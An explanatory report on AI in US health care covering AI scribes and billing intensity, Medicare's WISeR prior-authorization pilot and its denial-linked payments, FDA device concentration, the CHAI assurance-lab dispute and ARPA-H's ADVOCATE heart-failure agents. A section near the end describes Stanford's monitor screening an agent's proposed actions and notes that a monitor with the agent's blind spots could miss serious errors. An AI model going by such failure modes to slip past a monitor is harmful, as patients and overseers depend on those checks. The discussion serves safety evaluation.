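The Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, reported in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (July 2026) that the tools' overall effect on spending is uncertain and that it found few independent studies of their accuracy. It also noted that some AI scribes may not store recordings or transcripts, which undercuts Trilliant's reassurance that insurers can always check a bill against a digital record of the visit.

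Industry opinion has moved faster than the data. Caroline Pearson, director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates digital health products, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers agree in private that AI scribes raise coding intensity. In April she told Axios that there was no good data yet for 2025, the year scribes came into wide use. By October her institute had concluded that scribes and billing tools were raising costs. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF figure. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports that a newer Blue Cross study estimates the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025.

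Better evidence may come soon from a University of Minnesota team that is using national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes. The study is due to finish in December 2026 (McDill, 2026). It should help distinguish higher productivity from heavier coding, but claims data cannot show whether a higher code was justified.

Whether the higher billing codes are accurate may matter less to the JAMA article's argument than to insurers. Oakes gives the example of a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130, although the patient receives the same treatment. Even if the new code is accurate, someone pays $30 more and the patient is no healthier. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the article's warning, that AI scribes probably raise spending without an established benefit to patients' health. It does not show that scribes harm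 patients directly.

### Paying reviewers to deny

Insurers have responded to higher codes with their own automation. Many now flag unusual bills at levels 4 and 5 and pay them one level lower, according to Advisory Board. The hospital association complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical record. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the companies that sell billing tools blame the billing system, not AI.

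Prior authorization affects patients more directly, because a payer can refuse a treatment before it happens. According to *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026), reports of blanket denials assisted by AI have increased, especially in Medicare Advantage, the private Medicare plans. Traditional, government-run Medicare rarely required prior authorization. That changed on 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

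In each state, a technology company reviews requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS encourages the companies to use AI, and a clinician must review every denial. A doctor can skip the request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how the companies earn their money. For each denial that stands, CMS starts with the average Medicare spending on that service in the area. It subtracts a discount for the share of claims that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company receives 25 percent of the remainder, adjusted for its quality score. With average spending of $1,000 and a discount of 10 percent, the calculation is:

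$1,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $225

A company earns nothing for an approval. It receives full payment if its quality score is 85 percent or higher, 95 percent of that payment if the score is 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent if the score is lower. In the example, a company with the worst possible score would still receive $202.50. It could make up the whole penalty by issuing about 11 percent more denials, if those denials were not overturned and CMS took no other action.

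CMS does have other safeguards. It says in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that it audits decisions and can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the pilot. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like. The company must review each resubmission at its own expense, and it loses its fee if a timely resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS argues that this rewards companies for getting the first decision right.

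The argument works for denials that doctors contest. If the doctor or patient gives up, the company keeps its fee even if the denial was wrong, unless an audit catches it. The quality score measures accuracy and timeliness, where accuracy means agreement with Medicare's coverage rules. It does not measure what happens to patients afterwards, although CMS lists spending on services "that will improve patient well-being" among the pilot's goals. This is close to the situation the JAMA article warns about, and here a public agency designed the incentive.

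It is unknown whether the companies have tuned their AI to this incentive. Jeff Marr, a health economist at Brown University, calls the models "a complete black box" in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026).

Through a lawsuit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records from CMS, which Cohen (2026) presents in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. For comparison, Medicare Advantage plans denied 12 percent of requests in 2025, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands — and where data still falls short*.

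The rate above 50 percent is not directly comparable with the 12 percent rate, though the gap is alarming. CMS picked services that it already suspected of overuse, and a denied request may succeed on a later attempt. Traditional Medicare also offers little basis for comparison, because doctors there seldom had to ask for approval. But in March CMS itself wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Hanson adds that CMS's warning letters to the companies are not proof that patients lost care they needed.

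The best measurement so far comes from a research letter in JAMA in October 2026, in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the use of services in the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, patients in those states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

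The letter includes data on services that CMS had planned to add to the pilot but never did. Their use showed no significant change, as Levin-Scherz (2026) explains in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, so the pilot very likely caused the drop. The study could not isolate the effect of AI because the AI and the approval requirement were introduced together. Human reviewers with the same powers might have produced the same result.

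The gap between the pilot states and the others narrowed in the second quarter, perhaps because doctors had learned what the reviewers wanted, as Barnett suggests. Delays may also explain some of the early drop, since the companies had large backlogs in those months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February. According to Hanson, hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two.

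Neprash says the team cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If the injections were useless, patients avoided a pointless procedure and Medicare saved money, so a tool built to cut costs would also have served patients' health. If the injections were needed, patients were left in pain and a contractor may still have collected a fee, because the payment formula does not distinguish wasteful care from necessary care.

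### Who could require evidence about patients

The FDA cannot close this gap, because it has no authority over billing software, scribes that only write notes, or the programs insurers use to review requests. CMS could close it most easily in the pilot, where it already scores the companies and says it may tie their pay to additional measures in future. It also holds the Medicare claims that would show whether patients who were refused an injection later needed surgery or emergency care.

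CMS can influence the use of AI scribes mainly through what it pays. Oakes suggests CMS could change payment rates for certain visit codes if coding intensity keeps rising. That would limit spending but produce no evidence about health. The federal health IT office could have used its certification program, but with HTI-5 it is reducing what developers must disclose.

Washington State prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying prior authorization, and Texas, Arizona and Maryland have similar laws, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. These laws put a person in charge of the decision but do not require proof that patients do well, and Washington's law does not protect patients in the federal pilot.

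The Practice Fusion settlement went further by requiring an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before the company could use it, but it bound only one company, which had already admitted a crime. Buyers could demand outcome data in their contracts, preferably from trials that also measure costs, but a health system that earns more from higher billing codes has little reason to ask what else its AI scribe achieves.

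Congress has so far debated whether the pilot should exist. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's attempt to cut off the pilot's funding stalled. The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026. Ending the pilot would remove one bad incentive but would not change AI scribes or private insurers' tools. Congress would have to pass another law to let the FDA demand outcome evidence for administrative software.

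## Large technology firms, start-ups and academic developers

Large developers can more easily afford to gather evidence that an AI tool helps patients than small ones can. In passages of their JAMA article that RAPS quotes, Warraich and his coauthors write that large technology companies have the "capital, computational resources, and expertise" to develop AI, while start-ups, entrepreneurs and universities may bring fresh ideas. They want regulators to balance the needs of both groups. They also call it a "daunting task" to find ways for all developers, including small ones, to keep their models safe and effective throughout the life cycle and in diverse settings.

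### How the cost of evidence depends on size

In an invented example, two companies each spend $300,000 a year on testing and monitoring similar tools. The first sells to 300 hospitals and spends $1,000 per customer, while the second sells to five and spends $60,000 per customer. Even if the second company has the better tool, it must charge far more or lose money until it grows. A university team that gives its model away has no sales to cover these costs.

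The burden shifts to small hospitals when each hospital has to gather the evidence itself. If a local evaluation costs $60,000 a year, a health system that uses the tool on 60,000 patients pays $1 per patient, while a rural hospital with 2,000 patients pays $30. Small sellers are no worse off than large ones in this case. The JAMA article calls for both kinds of evidence, so it would put pressure on both small sellers and small hospitals.

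Local evaluation may also help large vendors indirectly. A hospital that can afford to evaluate only a few tools will probably start with those from a vendor it already uses, and nearly four in five hospitals with predictive models get some of those models from their EHR developer.

The FDA does reduce one cost for small companies by charging them lower user fees. For fiscal year 2027, its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists a standard 510(k) fee of $28,653 and a small business fee of $7,163. For a De Novo request, the fees are $191,020 and $47,755. The FDA says companies with gross receipts or sales of $100 million or less qualify for the small business fees.

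The discount covers a large share of the fee but is small compared with the cost of evidence. On a 510(k) submission it saves $21,490, or about 7 percent of one year's testing and monitoring in the example. Even with the discount, the company with five customers pays $1,433 per customer, compared with $96 for the company with 300 customers, which pays the full fee. The discount also applies mainly when a company submits a product, whereas the article's "daunting task" continues for as long as hospitals use the product. Under a draft agreement described in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, small American companies could also avoid the annual registration fee, now $13,785, without proving financial hardship.

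### Which companies hold the authorizations

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is spread across many companies rather than dominated by a few large ones, which suggests that the cost of evidence has not kept small companies out. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, sorted the 1,614 entries up to June 2026 into 559 corporate groups. GE HealthCare had 109 entries and Siemens Healthineers 96. The top ten groups together held 27.7 percent of entries, and 58.1 percent of groups had only one.

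Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. The list scores 133.5, and it does not seem to be getting more concentrated. Six companies held 24.5 percent of the devices when the list had 952, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. The same six hold 23.5 percent of the entries in Alshahrani's data, although the two studies may have grouped subsidiaries differently.

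Imaging systems with AI built in, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, are an exception. They make up about a quarter of the entries, and seven large manufacturers hold 72 percent of them. Building this equipment is much harder for a start-up than writing software that reads scans.

Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, also found that most companies had only one authorization. They think this could be because the industry is young or because small companies struggle to pay for repeated submissions. Alshahrani found that half the groups joined the list in 2023 or later, which gives some support to the first explanation, since many have had little time to get a second product authorized. Small companies can clearly get a first product onto the market, but it is less clear how many can afford to keep monitoring it.

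Small companies may also account for a disproportionate share of the innovation. Across all medical devices, 81 percent of those submitting De Novo requests, which are for new kinds of device, qualified as small businesses in fiscal 2025, compared with 51 percent for 510(k) submissions, according to the FDA. This fits the article's view that newcomers bring ideas, though there were only 69 De Novo requests that year.

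The first company to get a new type of device authorized also makes clearance easier for its competitors. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery on a brain scan. Alshahrani counted 85 later 510(k) clearances in the same product category by mid-2026, from 27 corporate groups. Those companies could compare their products with an existing device, which the first sponsor could not do.

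This reveals little about the large technology companies that the article discusses. GE and Siemens make medical equipment, and neither Google nor Microsoft is among the ten companies with the most entries on the list of authorizations. A technology company can be powerful in health care without appearing on the list, for example by supplying the language model inside another company's product. The list also counts authorizations, not sales, so a company with one entry might have many customers or none.

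### The dispute over shared laboratories

Developers could spend less on evidence if they shared laboratories that already had suitable patient data. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national network of them. Its nine authors included Tazbaz, who later wrote the JAMA article with Warraich and Califf; Micky Tripathi, who led the federal health IT office at the time; and Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). CHAI took on the project and planned about 30 laboratories.

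If such a laboratory could replace the example's $300,000 of testing for $60,000, the small seller's cost per customer would fall from $60,000 to $12,000, and the large seller's from $1,000 to $200. The large seller would still pay one-sixtieth as much per customer, but the gap would shrink from $59,000 to $11,800, which a good product might overcome.

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* considered two alternatives to a national network of laboratories. Small hospitals would be at a disadvantage if every hospital ran its own laboratory, and having large AI developers run the laboratories would create ethical problems.

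CHAI's early partners included Microsoft and Google, according to Duke AI Health's *Building Better Guardrails for Algorithmic Medicine*. It grew to more than 3,000 members, including start-ups, hospitals and patient advocates, but critics thought the large companies had too much influence. Gizmodo quotes Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, who said in May 2024 that assurance laboratories showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", in which an industry takes control of its own regulation. House Republicans later objected to fee-based laboratories "comprised of companies that compete", according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in the outcome because it invests in start-ups, made a similar argument.

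Tazbaz and Tripathi held nonvoting seats on CHAI's board until July 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Their presence on the board made the group look more official than it was.

In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), Anderson said that laboratories should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose models they test. This rule would stop a laboratory from approving a business partner's product. It might not stop a laboratory from judging a rival's product, because a rival may have no commercial ties to the vendor and still want its product to fail. When about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and who would pay for the tests.

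The network never opened. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed around the beginning of 2025, after conversations with hospitals. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Hospitals wanted help monitoring the tools they already had more than they wanted help choosing new ones, so CHAI began recommending companies that help with monitoring.

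CHAI certified one testing partnership, in which the company BeeKeeperAI uses data from two medical schools to test heart failure algorithms. The partnership cannot provide local validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. Central testing makes evidence cheaper for the seller, but each hospital still has to check whether the tool works on its own patients.

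The federal government had turned against CHAI by October 2025. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused the Biden administration of giving CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to stifle start-ups. They wrote that HHS would not fund assurance laboratories or let any private group act as a government-backed regulator.

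The accusation goes too far. O'Neill and Makary name no start-up that CHAI blocked, and O'Neill stressed that the group has no regulatory authority, according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. His other worry, that start-ups might feel they had to join CHAI to compete, is more plausible. CHAI could act as a gatekeeper without legal power if hospitals came to expect its approval. Fierce Healthcare reports that some start-ups share revenue with CHAI on undisclosed terms instead of paying a membership fee.

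Anderson denies that CHAI is a gatekeeper or a quasi-regulator, and says it worked with the government only when asked. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the article appeared, although Anderson says no health system did. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025) describes a broader shift in federal policy from reducing risks to developing and deploying AI quickly. The looser FDA guidance and the HTI-5 rule are consistent with this shift.

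### ADVOCATE, a federal program for heart failure

HHS refused to fund assurance laboratories, but it is funding shared testing through a program called ADVOCATE (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation). HHS's research agency, ARPA-H, announced the program in January 2026, with Warraich as program manager. ADVOCATE aims to produce the first FDA-authorized AI agent for heart patients, a system that can carry out parts of their care by itself. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million program.

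A clinician would prescribe the agent to a patient. According to ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the agent would read the patient's health record and data from wearable devices, answer questions, suggest diagnoses and change some prescriptions. Warraich deliberately chose a narrow purpose. He says in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorize a technology that improves outcomes for people with heart failure.

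Six teams won awards:

| Team | Task | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Agent for patients | Clinical decision engine with a language model that patients talk to |
| Tempus AI | Agent for patients | Extension of its Olivia health app, with closer analysis when a patient's health changes |
| UpDoc | Agent for patients | Language model for conversation, with clinician-built rules that check every proposed action |
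| Stanford University | Monitoring system | Filter for unusual outputs, then rule-based screening, then an AI auditor |
| Duke University | Trial | Five health systems and rural sites, using two brands of EHR |
| Kaiser Permanente | Trial | About 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centers |

The government's objection to CHAI evidently did not extend to its members. Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins were also among CHAI's founding health systems, and Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently for ARPA-H.

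Stanford's monitor may matter more than any of the agents, because it is supposed to work for other diseases too. It checks what an agent proposes and either lets the agent proceed or sends the proposal to a clinician. ARPA-H wants agents to make serious errors less than 3 percent of the time by the end of the second year, and wants the monitor to be more than 95 percent accurate at judging them.

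If an agent made 1,000 decisions, including 30 serious errors, a monitor that judged both good and bad decisions correctly 95 percent of the time would catch 28 or 29 of the errors and also flag about 48 good decisions. Clinicians would review 77 decisions instead of 1,000, and one or two serious errors would reach patients. But if the monitor had the same blind spots as the agent, it could miss many more errors. ARPA-H therefore requires the two systems to be developed separately.

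ARPA-H "strongly preferred" an open-source monitor but did not require one. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that open source would be "really nice" for the monitor, while the heart agents will almost certainly be proprietary. An open-source monitor would spare small developers the cost of building their own and let hospitals inspect how it works. Hospitals would still need staff to handle the cases it flags.

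### What the trials can show

The health systems will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care. ARPA-H lists the outcomes as hospitalizations for heart failure and other cardiovascular disease, emergency and urgent care visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. The trials will also collect data on costs and use of care to help payers such as Medicare decide what to pay for an agent.

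Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million, and half of the 2,500 patients in its trial will get usual care. If 20 percent of the usual-care group were hospitalized during the trial, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a lower rate of 16 percent in the other group. It would have the same chance of detecting a difference in deaths if 10 percent of the usual-care group and about 7 percent of the other group died. These rates are assumptions, but they suggest the trial could miss a modest effect on survival. Duke's results may help, since ARPA-H wants both trials to use standardized methods.

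The companies must submit their FDA application within 24 months of the contract award, but the call for proposals schedules the randomized trials for the 15 months after that. The FDA may therefore have to start its review using comparisons of the agents with cardiologists, partly on simulated patients, before anyone knows whether the agents keep people out of hospital.

It is also uncertain how much autonomy the trials will test. Tempus (2026), which will receive up to $9.5 million, describes an agent that delivers care "without direct human intervention". Kaiser Permanente plans "appropriate cardiologist oversight" and says the AI will help patients and their physicians make treatment decisions. A good result at Kaiser would support using an assistant under a cardiologist's supervision. It would be weaker evidence for using an agent in counties with no cardiologist, where ARPA-H says the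 need is greatest. Duke's rural sites could be more informative about such counties.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous AI in heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety." The association represents doctors, whose work this AI might partly replace, but the concern is reasonable. A wrong dose of a heart drug can kill, and no one has yet shown that an AI monitor can replace a doctor's checks.

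ADVOCATE resembles the JAMA article in several ways, but any link between them is inferred. In his statements to ARPA-H and Fierce Healthcare, Warraich cites the shortage of cardiologists and the need for an FDA precedent as reasons for the program. He does not describe it as a test of the article's claims.

ADVOCATE assigns defined responsibilities to developers, health systems, an outside evaluator and the FDA. Because ARPA-H is paying, the program cannot show whether hospitals would do their share without federal money. It will measure patients' health alongside costs, as the article recommends. But none of the agents is designed to maximize revenue, so a good result would not show what happens when a health system later adjusts an agent to save money.

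ADVOCATE gives its developers capital, one of the advantages that the article attributes to large technology companies. The participating health systems also give them access to patient records. ARPA-H invited small businesses and universities to apply. However, Tempus is publicly traded and says it has one of the world's largest libraries of medical data, and the only university building AI in the program is working on the monitor. Large technology companies are also involved. DCRI, the Duke institute running one of the trials, names Amazon Web Services as a collaborator. ARPA-H excluded proposals to develop a foundation model, the general-purpose AI on which an agent runs, from scratch, so the winners must build on existing models. If they license these from large technology companies, they will depend on those companies for updates and be subject to their prices long after the federal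 funding ends.
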